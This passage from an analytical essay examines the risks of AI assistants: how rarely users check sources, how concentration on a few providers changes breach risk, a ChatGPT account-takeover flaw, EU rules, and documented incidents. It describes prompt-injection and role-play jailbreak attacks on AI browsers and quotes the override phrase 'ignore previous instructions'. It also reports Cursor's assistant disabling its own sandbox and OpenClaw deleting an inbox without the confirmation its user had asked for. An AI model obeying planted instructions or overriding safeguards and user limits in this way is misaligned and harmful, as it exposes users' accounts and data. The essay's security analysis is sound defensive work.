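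The critics' first claim holds up best for the assistant's choice of product. If an assistant tells Ana that a pair of headphones has 30 hours of battery life and costs $140, she can check both in a minute. But to check that it was the best pair under $150, she would have to do the search she had asked the assistant to do. The links show what the assistant found in favour of its pick and nothing about the pairs it never mentioned, so she couldn't tell from them whether the recommendation was biased.

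### How often people open the links

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) has the best data on real behaviour. In March 2025, 900 American adults let Pew record their browsing, which included 68,879 different Google searches. About 18% of the searches produced an AI summary, and 88% of the summaries cited at least three sources. People clicked on a cited source in 1% of their visits to pages with a summary.

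Users clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits when the search produced a summary and 15% when it didn't. They ended their browsing session on 26% of pages with a summary, compared with 16% of pages without one. Longer searches and questions are more likely to produce a summary, so these differences might have come from the kind of search. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), which has the same headline figures, found that both differences remained after controlling for the main features of the search.

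The 1% may be too low as a measure of how often people check summaries. Pew counted clicks on only the first three links in each summary, and a person who wants to check a summary may click on an ordinary result instead. But people clicked on ordinary results in only 8% of visits, and most of them were probably looking for more information, not testing the summary.

Chatbot users seem to check sources somewhat more often, though the measurements are weaker. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found in its user study that ChatGPT users clicked on about 12% of references and hovered over about 22% to see a preview, the highest rates for any assistant in the study. Participants remained satisfied even with assistants whose references were less accurate. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, cites a survey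 in which one in four ChatGPT users said they click through to links. The real share is probably lower, since people tend to overstate their good habits.

Changing how an assistant shows its sources does little to get people to open them. *Seeing to Think?* (2026) compared four ways of showing sources, including a sidebar and a pop-up card. People explored the citations more when the design kept them visible, but in every version they opened the full text less than once per round of the task.

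Suppose ChatGPT is wrong in 9% of answers, as in Forum AI's test, and a user opens a source for 12% of all answers. If the user is no more likely to check wrong answers than right ones, then out of 1,000 answers, 90 are wrong and the user checks about 11 of those. The other 79 go unnoticed unless the user already knows enough to spot the error.

Users may be suspicious at the wrong times. In the experiment in *The Decision to Verify* (2026), trust in chatbots was the strongest predictor of whether people checked an answer, and people who trusted them more were less likely to look at another source. People who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot went to other websites. Knowing more about how chatbots work didn't make people check more often, but it did make them more accurate when the chatbot was wrong. The researchers think those who knew more judged the evidence better once they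 had it.

The data support the claim that people mostly don't check, but they don't show that assistants made people careless. Even without an AI summary, the users Pew studied clicked on a result in only 15% of visits, and they learned less from a result they didn't open than they would from a summary. Many of the people who don't click now leave with an answer. According to the EBU and BBC, just over a third of British adults say they completely trust AI to produce accurate summaries, as do almost half of those under 35.

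### Wrong addresses and phone numbers

Ana can check for most errors before she acts. She can read the battery life on the maker's site before deciding whether to buy. But the obvious way to check a login address or a customer service number is to use it. If she asks for her bank's login page and the assistant gives her a fake link, clicking it takes her to a page that a criminal designed to look right. If she calls a fake number, the person who answers will say that the number is the bank's.

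The assistant can get such a detail wrong even if no attacker has planted anything in its context window. A model that answers from memory may produce a plausible address that nobody owns. The address is harmless until somebody registers it, and a criminal can find out which addresses an assistant tends to make up by asking it the questions customers ask.

The accuracy tests can't show how often this happens, because they used news and civic questions and their error rates don't apply to login pages. The most similar error measured is retrieval failure, since an assistant that picks the wrong news page could also pick the wrong bank page. Famous banks have well-indexed sites, so the risk is likely greater for a small credit union or a local utility, whose real page is harder to distinguish from a copy.

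The critics' second claim matters most here and is also the easiest to act on. Ana can find her bank's phone number on the back of her card, and she can type its web address from a statement or use a bookmark. None of this takes skill in judging sources. But she has to recognise that she shouldn't ask an assistant for these details, and an assistant that answers in its usual tone gives her no reason to think so.

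### When the assistant is the better check

Assistants also correct people. In August 2026, for NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread since December 2025. For instance, Kremlin-aligned outlets had blamed Ukraine for Russia's shelling of a historic Ukrainian monastery, so the researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed it. Every chatbot given that question rejected the premise.

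Across all the questions, chatbots debunked the false story about three-quarters of the time. They failed less often than search engines, even though the comparison was rather generous to search engines. A page of search results failed only if all its relevant links gave false information, so it could pass with one good link that most people would never open. AI summaries above search results did worse than both chatbots and search engines. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of them. Google objected that such queries are rare and that many of the "failed" answers had offered useful context and links.

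These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that an assistant only distances people from the truth. A search engine tends to return pages that match the premise of a loaded question, whereas a chatbot's answer can correct the premise. Mike Caulfield, an expert on digital literacy at the University of Washington, told NPR that a chatbot found and explained to him the only debunking of a conspiracy theory, which was in Turkish. He now prefers to start with AI tools when he looks for sources outside his field. He also recommends asking the chatbot to recheck the evidence, because the second answer is usually better.

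But chatbots are less dependable when the user's mistake is small. Suzgun and colleagues changed a detail in questions about real news events, as people do when they half remember a story. Chatbots that had scored 88–96% on well-formed questions fell to between 19% and 70%, and the most easily misled one accepted the false detail 64% of the time. Chatbots can usually find fact-checks of a famous piece of propaganda, but there are none for a mistake like Ana's belief that a certain pair of headphones is waterproof.

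Web search helps with many of these questions. When Suzgun and colleagues switched it off, accuracy fell by 31–46%. Amani and colleagues found that GPT-5.3, Grok and DeepSeek gave more factual answers with search than without it, but Claude's average score was slightly lower with search.

NPR's experiment tested only the chatbots' answers, so it can't show how many readers would give up a false belief. It does show that an assistant can be a good first step for someone who then reads the sources, as Caulfield does professionally. A person who stops at the answer relies on what the chatbot said that day, which was a proper correction about three times out of four on NPR's questions.

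## Does reliance on a few assistants make failures larger?

If an assistant gives a user a thief's phone number, other people may call it too. Critics are partly right that chatbots make failures larger because so many people and accounts depend on a few of them. This reliance makes the worst failures larger, but it doesn't by itself increase the expected number of victims over the years.

### Many accounts and many people

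The claim combines what I'll call account concentration, where one assistant can reach many of a person's accounts, and provider concentration, where many people depend on the same company.

Suppose, using invented figures, that Ana has five accounts and a thief has a 1% chance each year of getting into each one. She should expect to lose 0.05 accounts a year. She then connects all five to an assistant with a 1% yearly chance of a breach that exposes them all. Her old passwords still work, so the old risks remain, and the assistant roughly doubles her expected losses. The added losses would also come all at once. That may be worse than losing the accounts one at a time, because a thief with both her shop account and her mail can place an order and delete the receipt.

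One account could give access to many others even before assistants existed. Anyone who can read Ana's mail can use it to reset many of her other passwords, so an assistant connected only to her mail also has indirect access to those accounts.

One chatbot can also produce both kinds at once. In June 2026, Krebs on Security reported that more large online platforms were letting AI chatbots handle requests to recover locked accounts. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, compared these chatbots to human support staff, whom attackers can talk into handing over someone else's account. Ana is exposed to this if she has an account with a platform that uses such a chatbot, even if she never uses an assistant herself.

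### One assistant or ten

Two hypothetical arrangements for a million people illustrate provider concentration. In one, everybody uses the same assistant, which has a 1% chance each year of a breach that exposes all its users. In the other, ten assistants have 100,000 users each, and each assistant has an independent 1% chance each year of such a breach.

The expected number of victims is the same with one assistant or ten. With one, it is 0.01 × 1,000,000, or 10,000 a year. With ten, it is 10 × 0.01 × 100,000, which is also 10,000. Ana's own risk is 1% either way, and only the pattern of the harm differs.

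| In a given year | One assistant | Ten independent assistants |
|---|---|---|
| No breach | 99% | 90.4% |
| Exactly 100,000 victims | 0% | 9.1% |
| 200,000 victims or more | 1% | 0.4% |
| All million people | 1% | Practically zero |
| Expected victims | 10,000 | 10,000 |

If a million people are split evenly among ten assistants, each breached about once a century, a breach happens about once a decade and usually affects 100,000 people. If they all use one assistant, a breach happens about once a century and affects all of them. The number of victims over time is about the same, but a million at once is probably worse than ten separate groups of 100,000, because banks would have to handle a million complaints in the same week and nobody could move to an assistant that still worked. Providers also learn from small breaches elsewhere before they have one themselves.

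The ten assistants protect people only if they fail independently. Suppose all ten run on the same model, and half of each assistant's 1% yearly risk of failure comes from flaws in that model. The expected number of victims is still about 10,000, but the chance that everyone is hit in the same year rises from practically zero to about 0.5%.

Ana also can't get the benefit of the ten assistants by using several herself. If she connects two independent assistants to her mail, a thief has two ways in, and her yearly risk rises from 1% to about 2%. She can still use several assistants to compare answers without giving any of them access to her accounts.

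### What changes the expected number

The comparison assumes that an assistant with a million users and one with 100,000 are equally likely to fail. There are reasons to think the larger one is more likely to fail, and others to think it is less likely.

An attacker who breaks the larger assistant gets ten times as many accounts for the same work, so more attackers will try, and they will have reason to spend longer on it. If the extra effort raised the yearly chance of a successful attack to 3%, the expected number of victims would be 30,000 a year.

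A larger provider can also spend more on defence, since a security team costs about the same however many users it protects. It can fix every copy of its product with one update. Smaller companies don't always keep up, and some AI browser makers have fallen behind on Chrome's fixes. If better defence cut the chance of a breach to 0.5%, the expected number of users affected would fall to 5,000, although a breach would still affect every user.

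So one large assistant reduces expected harm only if its defences improve by more than its attackers do.

### The ChatGPT account takeover

The best recent test of these ideas is a flaw in ChatGPT's website that the security firm Parameter found in October 2026. It is the shared-link bug that served earlier as an example of an ordinary coding mistake. Goyal (2026), in *Do the Math*, explains how the attack worked:

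1. ChatGPT can display a small web page that the model has written. It runs the page's code in a restricted frame at a different web address, so the same-origin policy keeps that code away from the user's chats. This protection worked.
2. A graph in the same conversation loaded MathLive, a mathematics library with an on-screen keyboard. The keyboard accepted messages from any window without checking who had sent them.
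3. The code in the frame sent the keyboard a new layout containing HTML. MathLive inserted it into the main ChatGPT page, where it created a second frame without restrictions. The browser treated this frame as part of ChatGPT's own site.
4. ChatGPT's rules blocked unknown scripts but allowed scripts from YouTube, and one YouTube address could be made to return code of the attacker's choosing.

The attacker's code then ran in the session of any signed-in user who opened the link. Parameter confirmed that the code could list the victim's conversations, open one the victim had never shared, and send the contents to an outside server. Those conversations would include anything Ana's assistant had told her about her mail.

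Parameter reported the flaw on 18 October, and OpenAI fixed it on 26 October, according to Infobae's *Un fallo de ChatGPT permitía acceder a conversaciones privadas* (2026). Parameter tested the attack only on its own accounts and found no evidence that anyone had used it on real users. That finding is weaker than one based on OpenAI's logs would be, because an outside firm can't see everything that happened on OpenAI's servers.

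Everyone who used the website shared the flaw because the same code served them all, but the harm would have spread more slowly because the attacker had to get each victim to open a link. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Patches Account Takeover Vulnerabilities in ChatGPT* describes a flaw from March 2023 that also required victims to open a link, which stored their session details where the attacker could collect them. Neither flaw would have exposed every user at once, as the breach in the million-person example does. But a link to a ChatGPT conversation leads to OpenAI's real site, so even a cautious person might open it, and an attacker could post one on a busy forum.

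The repair is good evidence for the advantages of a central provider. It took eight days, and users had nothing to install because OpenAI made it on its own servers, as RBC-Ukraine's *ChatGPT мог слить приватные чаты через одну ссылку* notes. MathLive changed its default setting on 31 October, but other websites that use the library benefit only when their developers install the new version. Products from unrelated companies can also have the same weakness because they use the same library.

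On the other hand, the reward for reporting the vulnerability was small compared with its value to attackers. OpenAI paid $5,000, which Willison (2026), in *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts*, called "a bit cheap" for such a serious flaw. If a product with over a billion users attracts more criminals, its provider also has to reward honest reporting more.

OpenAI may not be able to repair prompt injection as quickly. It could close the MathLive hole completely by changing some code. A model trained to resist planted instructions reaches every user just as quickly, but the training only makes attacks succeed less often.

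### One application for more of a person's life

OpenAI has been combining its products, which increases account concentration. Gruber (2026) quotes a May report in Wired about a planned "super app" that would join ChatGPT, the coding agent Codex and the Atlas browser in one desktop application. The app arrived in July, and Atlas closed in August. The always-on dots, which learn their user's preferences, followed in September and reached European subscribers on 2 December, according to Playtech.ro's *ChatGPT trece la nivelul următor în Europa* (2026).

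A thief who took over a chatbot account in 2023 could read old conversations. An account that can also be used to browse the web, make payments and handle connected email is much more valuable to steal.

A failure in one part of an application doesn't have to expose everything the application can reach. The desktop version of ChatGPT Work, the part of ChatGPT that carries out longer tasks, can use files and programs on the user's computer with permission. In a July note that Willison quotes, OpenAI said that those files stayed on the computer and that tasks run in the cloud didn't appear in the desktop version. Someone who broke into the cloud side would therefore not automatically have had the local files. But such separations inconvenience users, so providers will be tempted to remove them.

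These assistants are also hard to understand. Gruber complains that the combined ChatGPT is confusing. He thinks OpenAI was copying Claude, which he complains has separate features called Extensions, Plugins, Capabilities, Skills and Connectors. He was criticising the design, but people who can't tell these features apart will also struggle to work out what they have given an assistant access to.

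### How many people rely on the same few

ChatGPT's weekly users grew by about a third between February and December 2026, according to Sostav's *Число пользователей с платной подпиской на ChatGPT превысило 100 млн* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. In the European Union, its search function had 159.1 million monthly users, far fewer than Google Search but more than Microsoft's Bing, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026).

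These user counts can't be turned into market shares, because someone who uses ChatGPT at home and Gemini on a phone counts once for each company. The figures show that a fault in ChatGPT could reach a very large number of people, but not how many of those people have no other assistant.

The number of brands can also make the market look more varied than it is. *Between Search and Platform* (2026), a paper on ChatGPT's legal status, mentions that Apple has built ChatGPT into its voice assistant, Siri. The paper doesn't discuss security, but this means some requests to Siri go to OpenAI. Perplexity's Comet ran on models from Anthropic and Google when Wang and colleagues tested it. Someone who switched from Claude to Comet to avoid a weakness in Claude might still be using Claude.

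### Why people stay

The argument that unhappy users can easily switch assistants is most plausible for people who only ask questions, because they can ask a rival chatbot the same thing in another tab. Users who have connected their accounts would have to reconnect them all, teach the new assistant their preferences and remember to withdraw the old one's access. If they forget that last step, their accounts are exposed through two assistants instead of one. Some providers can import a rival's saved notes, but not its permissions.

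Defaults probably matter even more. Android runs on about 60% of smartphones in the European Union, according to TechSpot's *The EU is forcing Google to give rival AI assistants the same* (2026), and Google has built Gemini deeply into it. The European Commission found that rival assistants had trouble accessing voice activation and the permissions needed to act in other apps, as Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026) explains. A user may prefer a rival's answers but still use Gemini because it can set up a meeting and the rival can't.

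Smaller browsers gained users when EU rules made companies show people a choice of browsers, according to Tech Policy Press' *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes*. This suggests that defaults can be weakened. Choosing a first assistant is similarly easy, but a choice screen would do less for someone whose assistant already has two years of notes about them.

### Link shorteners, search engines and browsers

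People already depend on a few companies to reach the web, and the older cases help to show what is new.

Link shorteners show how relying on one provider can make failures larger. A shortener replaces a long web address with a short one and forwards anyone who clicks on it. If the company closes, all its links can stop working on the same day. If an attacker takes over its system, every old link can lead to a malicious page, and nobody can tell from the short address. An assistant may also have access to the user's accounts, which a shortener does not. And while someone who clicks a short link can see the page's real address once it opens, an assistant can summarise a malicious page without the user seeing where the text came from.

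A search engine affects more people and more of their decisions, and a fault in its ranking can mislead all of them. People can still go directly to sites they know, but that protection weakens if they stop learning which sites to go to, as Judis fears.

Browsers are the closest comparison for an assistant with access to many of a user's accounts. A browser keeps its user signed in to dozens of sites and often stores the passwords. This is fairly safe, despite regular bugs, because browser makers isolate sites from each other and release fixes quickly. A few well-defended browsers have probably been safer than a hundred neglected ones would have been.

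The comparison with browsers supports defenders of assistants on repairs. But several AI browsers weakened the separation that makes relying on a few browsers tolerable, which supports the critics.

### What regulators have decided

European regulators have treated the largest assistant as a very large search service under one law, but they haven't named any assistant a gatekeeper under another.

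The Digital Services Act (DSA) puts stricter duties on search engines and platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies because it can search the web to answer queries, according to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply.

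The EU's Digital Services Act treats size as a source of risk, as critics do, but it mostly covers different harms. OpenAI will have to assess and reduce risks relating to illegal content, minors, users' wellbeing, fundamental rights, elections and public security, according to The National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act* (2026). A flaw that exposes private conversations would come closest to fundamental rights, which include privacy. None of these categories directly covers the risk of one fault reaching every user.

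The rules may do more about steering and checkability. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, say that OpenAI will need independent audits and a public archive of its advertisements, and that approved researchers will be able to request data from it. Researchers at AlgorithmWatch are already using the same right to study Google's AI Overviews. With that access, outsiders could look for patterns in ChatGPT's recommendations that Ana could not find in a single answer.

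It is unsettled how much of ChatGPT the rules cover. The 159.1 million figure counts users of its search function, and many conversations involve no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case that ordinary chat is a "related system" that OpenAI must also assess. If the Commission disagreed, the strictest rules could cover Ana's search for headphones but not the conversation in which she described her health.

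The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is a competition law that puts obligations on "gatekeepers", companies that control an important route between businesses and their customers. OpenAI isn't one of them. In its April 2026 review of the law, the Commission decided not to add generative AI to the list of services that can make a company a gatekeeper. The list already includes virtual assistants, and the Commission plans to assess whether some AI services belong there, according to The Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site that credits Tech Policy Press. Search engines are also on the list, so Vermeulen and Lemoine think that gatekeeper status for ChatGPT "no longer looks far-fetched" if OpenAI meets the law's other tests.

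OpenAI might argue that it controls no gateway because people can use several assistants. TikTok's owner made a similar argument about social networks. The Straits Times' *Setback for TikTok as EU court adviser backs gatekeeper label* reports that an adviser to the EU's top court rejected that argument on 15 October, saying that people's use of other networks doesn't in itself rule out TikTok being an important gateway. His opinion isn't binding, but the judges follow such opinions in about four cases out of five.

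So far regulators have mostly used competition law to help AI assistants against older gatekeepers. On 9 June the Commission provisionally ordered Meta to let rival assistants back onto WhatsApp, according to Mayer Brown's *What's Happening In Digital Markets Competition Regulation* (2026). It acted under the EU's general rules against abuse of dominance. On 16 July, in two decisions under the DMA, the Commission told Google to share anonymised search data with rivals, including AI services that search the web, and to open Android to their assistants. Google has appealed against both.

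The Android decision should reduce reliance on a few providers, but it also gives more companies deep access to people's phones. Bologa (2026), in *Europe Can Open Phones to Rival AI*, explains that Google may require security certification for five of the 11 features covered, including the ability to operate other apps through simulated taps. Users can waive this requirement for a particular assistant, and Google warns that scammers could exploit the waiver. The other six features, which include access to microphone, camera and screen data, must be open to any app without certification. Consent and privacy law still apply, but Bologa points out that a user may understand why an assistant needs to read the screen without being able to judge whether it can keep that data secure.

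## What has gone wrong in use so far?

Europe's rules will give more assistants deep access to people's phones, and the assistants in use have already had problems. Researchers have made AI browsers leak login codes and buy from a fake shop. Thousands of live web pages carry instructions addressed to AI systems. Malicious browser extensions, a hijacked software update and an assistant's own mistake have also harmed real users.

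Writers on the subject often fail to distinguish demonstrations from criminal attempts and actual losses. Iqbal, for instance, says that attacks on assistants are "already manifesting in practice" and mentions hidden instructions on Reddit that made assistants leak their users' one-time login codes. At least part of the support for this is a demonstration by Brave, in which a researcher who wanted the flaw fixed attacked a real product. A demonstration shows that an attack can work, but not that criminals are trying it or that anybody has lost anything.

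### Attacks that researchers carried out themselves

The Reddit demonstration dates from July 2025 and involved Perplexity's browser, Comet. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, describes how a user opened a Reddit post and clicked the button that asks Comet to summarise the page. One of the comments contained hidden instructions. With no further action from the user, Comet looked up the user's email address in their Perplexity account, requested a login code, read the code in the user's Gmail and posted the address and the code in a reply on Reddit. Anyone who saw the reply in time could have taken over the Perplexity account.

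Perplexity had a fix two days after Brave reported a prompt injection flaw in Comet, but Brave found the next day that the fix was incomplete. By 13 August the flaw seemed fixed, and Brave published its findings a week later. Further tests then showed that Perplexity still hadn't fully stopped this kind of attack. In October, according to PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection*, Brave found that Comet also obeyed text in screenshots that was too faint for a person to notice. Brave makes a competing browser and benefits from bad news about Comet, but Perplexity acknowledged the original flaw, and repeated partial fixes are what one would expect if nobody can fully separate instructions from other text.

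Guardio, a company that sells protection against online scams, ran a simpler test. Its *Scamlexity* describes how researchers used a single request to an AI website builder to create a convincing imitation of a Walmart store, then sent Comet there to buy an Apple Watch. In some runs, Iqbal notes, Comet entered the saved address and card details without asking for confirmation and finished the purchase within seconds. iTnews' *AI browsers fall for scams and phishing, security researchers say* reports that this didn't happen every time. Comet also mistook an email from a Protonmail account for a task from Wells Fargo, opened the link in it and filled in the user's login details on a fake bank page.

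The shop and the bank page both fooled Comet without a planted instruction. Comet was trying to do what its user wanted and took the sites to be legitimate, so a model trained to ignore instructions on web pages could make the same mistake. A fixed rule requiring the assistant to ask before every payment would have given the user a chance to stop the purchase. Guardio says that people have learned to spot such scams, but the size of reported scam losses suggests that many haven't, and Guardio didn't test its fake shop on human shoppers for comparison.

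In June 2026 the browser security company LayerX got six AI browsers and extensions, including ChatGPT Atlas, Comet and Claude's browser extension, to act as if they were playing a game in which the usual rules didn't apply. All six then copied login credentials from a user's work account on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, and sent them to the attacker. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) says that the credentials were a harmless text file and that none of the six objected.

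LayerX says OpenAI fixed the problem in Atlas, Perplexity closed the report without acting, Anthropic's patch didn't work, and three smaller companies (Fellou, Genspark and Sigma) never replied. LayerX is describing private correspondence, and the companies may see it differently.

In August, researchers at the Black Hat security conference presented a set of attacks called PleaseFix. A malicious comment on social media redirected Atlas, and Claude in Chrome acted on a crafted email. According to PointGuard AI's *PleaseFix Hijacks Agentic Browsers Without User Approval*, asking for the user's approval didn't reliably stop every attack, which weakens the assumption that approval requests will catch whatever the model misses. The research did not confirm that criminals were using the attacks widely. Atlas shut down three days after the news coverage.

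Manus, an AI assistant that can connect to Gmail, normally detected instructions hidden in emails and warned the user. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reports that Salt Labs researchers disguised an instruction so that Manus ran their code before warning the user. The company behind Manus has since fixed the flaw.

Each of these demonstrations shows that one version of a product failed on one date. They are weak evidence of how often it would fail, because researchers seldom publish their failed attacks. Guardio's remark that Comet sometimes resisted is one of the few exceptions. Many of the demonstrations also come from companies that sell a remedy. The laboratories' own attack rates are a better guide to how often attacks succeed, because they count failed attacks as well as successful ones.

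### Extensions that give the assistant orders

A browser extension is a small program that adds features to a browser, and the browser normally limits it to what the user has allowed. According to *Flaw in Claude’s Chrome Extension Allows Threat Actors to Hijack AI Agents* (IANS, May 2026), LayerX also found that any other extension, even one with no special permissions, could slip instructions to Claude's extension. Claude could then read files and emails for the attacker, alter what the user saw and erase the evidence.

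This is the same problem as Hardy's compiler, because an extension that isn't allowed to read Ana's mail can do so through an assistant that is. Ana doesn't have to visit a malicious page, but she must have installed the malicious extension, which is a real obstacle for the attacker.

Other assistants have the same weakness. Four months later, *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) described how malicious extensions could manipulate the assistants in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon, as well as Claude in Chrome. The Washington researchers found that Edge's assistant couldn't type on a page, and they had no working attack on Chrome's, but their tests looked at hostile web pages. A browser can handle those fairly well and still be vulnerable to malicious extensions.

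### Five coding assistants

AI coding assistants now often include a small browser for viewing the website they are building. In October 2026 the firm Forever Security showed that, in all five products it tested, a web page or file opened in that browser could affect the computer running it. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* gives the companies' responses.

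| Product | What the attack achieved | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Ran a program on the user's computer after one keypress | Cursor fixed it on 1 October, three weeks after the report, but never replied to Forever |
| GitHub Copilot | Showed a genuine address above a fake sign-in page | GitHub fixed it on 13 October, before Forever had reported it |
| Claude Desktop | Let one file read the rest of the disk | Anthropic declined Forever's report of 23 July but accepted another firm's a day later |
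| VS Code | Let one file read the rest of the disk | Microsoft declined the report and had no fix by 29 October |
| Codex | Let one file read the rest of the disk | OpenAI hadn't answered the report of 27 July and had no fix by 29 October |

Anthropic and Microsoft declined, arguing that their products ask developers whether to trust a project before opening it. Gal Weizman, who wrote up the research, answers that the products are useless without that trust, so "everyone just hits 'Trust'". He is probably right about what people do. The companies have a point too, because opening a stranger's project has always carried some risk. But a prompt that nearly everyone accepts can't protect users much, as experience with other confirmation prompts suggests.

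In the Cursor case, the assistant ran commands in a sandbox, a restricted area meant to keep them away from the rest of the computer. When the sandbox blocked the attacker's command, the assistant switched the sandbox off and tried again, although nothing on the page had told it to. It seems to have treated the safeguard as an obstacle to finishing the job. The attack didn't succeed every time, and its success depended on which model Cursor was using.

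Most people will never open a stranger's software project, so the danger to someone like Ana is small. The study matters to the wider dispute because the weakness came from each company loosening an ordinary browser rule to make its assistant more useful, as the makers of several AI browsers had done with the same-origin policy.

Companies' responses in these cases follow no clear pattern. OpenAI fixed Atlas after LayerX's test, declined the Washington researchers' report and left Forever's report unanswered for three months. Mozilla confirmed the flaw in Tabstack a day after Brave reported it and fixed it within three weeks. Outside researchers can't count on companies to consider their reports, and users have no easy way to learn which reports a company has declined.

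### Instructions on live pages

To find out whether anyone plants prompt injections outside the laboratory, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses in the October 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They looked for 3,963 typical phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions". Two reviewers then removed tutorials and news articles that only discuss such phrases, which made up more than half of the matches. This left 12,075 real injections on 9,676 pages. The researchers found about 3,300 more through two search services for internet-connected machines.

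This works out at about one page in 124,000, close to the hypothetical rate of one in 100,000 used earlier to illustrate false alarms. In four cases out of five, the site's own operator, rather than a thief, had put the text there.

| Apparent aim | Injections | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal information or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
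| Reveal that a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Improve a product's or person's reputation | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

(Some injections had more than one aim, so the counts add up to more than the total.)

The most common text was an instruction to the model to return random numbers. Khodayari and colleagues class this as an attack, but a site owner tired of AI companies copying their pages might well use it in self-defence. Of the 13 attempts at theft, nine were aimed at the AI system's standing instructions and four at other secrets, and none of this looks much like an attempt to take money from a user's account.

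The injections most relevant to Ana are those that outsiders add to other people's sites, like the planted headphone review. The archive held only 220 of these, in users' comments and posts on 127 pages, or about one page in nine million. Commercial steering was more common. More than a thousand injections promoted a product or other content, and about 500 were instructions to give a positive review.

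In a study published in April 2026, Google searched the same archive. Software picked out suspicious phrases, Google's Gemini model judged their purpose, and people checked the results. Google found pranks, attempts at promotion, pages meant to trap AI programs in endless text, and a few attempts to steal data or delete files. One of the attempted thefts was plainly a site owner's experiment. Attackers hadn't taken up the more advanced methods that security researchers had published the year before.

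Google's most quoted result is that the number of pages in the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. This is hard to interpret because Google didn't publish a total, and a rise from 100 pages to 132 would mean something very different from a rise from 10,000 to 13,200. Google expects attacks to become more numerous and more sophisticated, even though it runs an AI browser and has reason to call the threat manageable.

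The most alarming survey comes from Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, which reported in March 2026 on pages that its own monitoring had flagged. Several of them went after money:

- One told AI agents to send $5,000 to a PayPal account.
- One urged them to buy a pair of $45 running shoes immediately by credit card.
- One tried to make them sign the user up for a paid plan.
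- One, a scam advertisement for "military glasses", contained 24 attempts to make an automated reviewer approve it.

Unit 42 says the last of these is the first attack on AI advertising checks it has seen, and it knows of no confirmed case of such an attack working on a checking system in use.

The most common aim in Unit 42's data was to produce nonsense output, at 28.6%, while 14.2% of the injections tried to destroy data and about 6% tried to cause an unauthorised payment. Unit 42 rated severity by what the injection's author intended, not by what happened, so a hidden instruction on a website to delete the database counts as critical, however unlikely any model is to obey it. Khodayari and colleagues found destructive commands in about 1% of their injections. Unit 42 gives no total and searched different material, so the gap could reflect a security company's focus on sites that already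 look malicious. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* presents ten more cases, from monitoring by Forcepoint, another security vendor.

Searches for known phrases miss reworded instructions, and Common Crawl leaves out most social media and everything behind a login, including email. These surveys show that crude planted text is rare on public pages and is seldom meant for theft, but they can't show how much skilled, targeted text there is.

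### Harm that reached real users

Malicious browser extensions give criminals an easier way to get what people tell their assistants than fooling a model. LayerX's *How We Discovered A Campaign of 16 Malicious Extensions* describes a set of Chrome extensions by one developer that posed as tools for improving ChatGPT but were made to steal users' ChatGPT accounts. VPN Central's *New “prompt poaching” attack steals AI chats through malicious browser extensions* cites Microsoft research on other extensions that collected people's conversations with ChatGPT and DeepSeek and the addresses of the pages they visited. VPN Central is a minor site, and its account is second-hand.

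In these cases the assistant worked normally while the thief read what the user could see. The thefts didn't involve prompt injection, and better models wouldn't help prevent them. They do support the critics' point about access, because people put their work, health and money worries into one account, which makes it valuable enough to target with a campaign of 16 extensions.

An attack on the coding assistant Cline used planted text to get unwanted software onto users' computers. Cline's makers used an AI model to sort incoming bug reports. On 28 January 2026, someone submitted a report whose title contained an instruction to install a package. The attacker combined this with several other weaknesses to get malicious software into Cline's official update, according to a security firm's analysis quoted by Krebs on Security. Thousands of systems ended up with a copy of the assistant OpenClaw,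 which had full access to the machine and which their owners had not asked for.

The Cline case is the best recorded support for the critics' premise about reach, since one sentence in a bug report contributed to thousands of unwanted installations. It is weaker evidence about assistants like Ana's, because the model that read the sentence belonged to a software company, the victims were mostly programmers, and the attack also needed ordinary security holes. Krebs on Security mentions no thefts from the affected machines.

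OpenClaw also caused the best-known incident without an attacker, in which it deleted Summer Yue's inbox. Krebs on Security reports that Yue had told the assistant to confirm before acting, and that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it. A limit enforced by the software would have prevented the deletion, which her instruction failed to do.

Other OpenClaw users have unknowingly exposed their assistants to strangers. Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional security tester, found hundreds of installations whose control page anyone on the internet could reach. A stranger could read months of private messages and the passwords and keys that the assistant used, and could change the messages its owner saw. O'Reilly showed that this was possible, but not that anyone had done it.

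The shopping cases fall somewhere between demonstrations and actual losses. Automated Home reports that Ask Silver, a service that checks suspected scams, found ChatGPT pointing shoppers to fake websites that copied British brands, including Russell & Bromley and Dunelm. F-Secure's *Cozy sweater, cold scam* describes a test in which ChatGPT's shopping tool identified a fraudulent boutique and its main product, but the tester had already described the sweater and given part of the shop's name.

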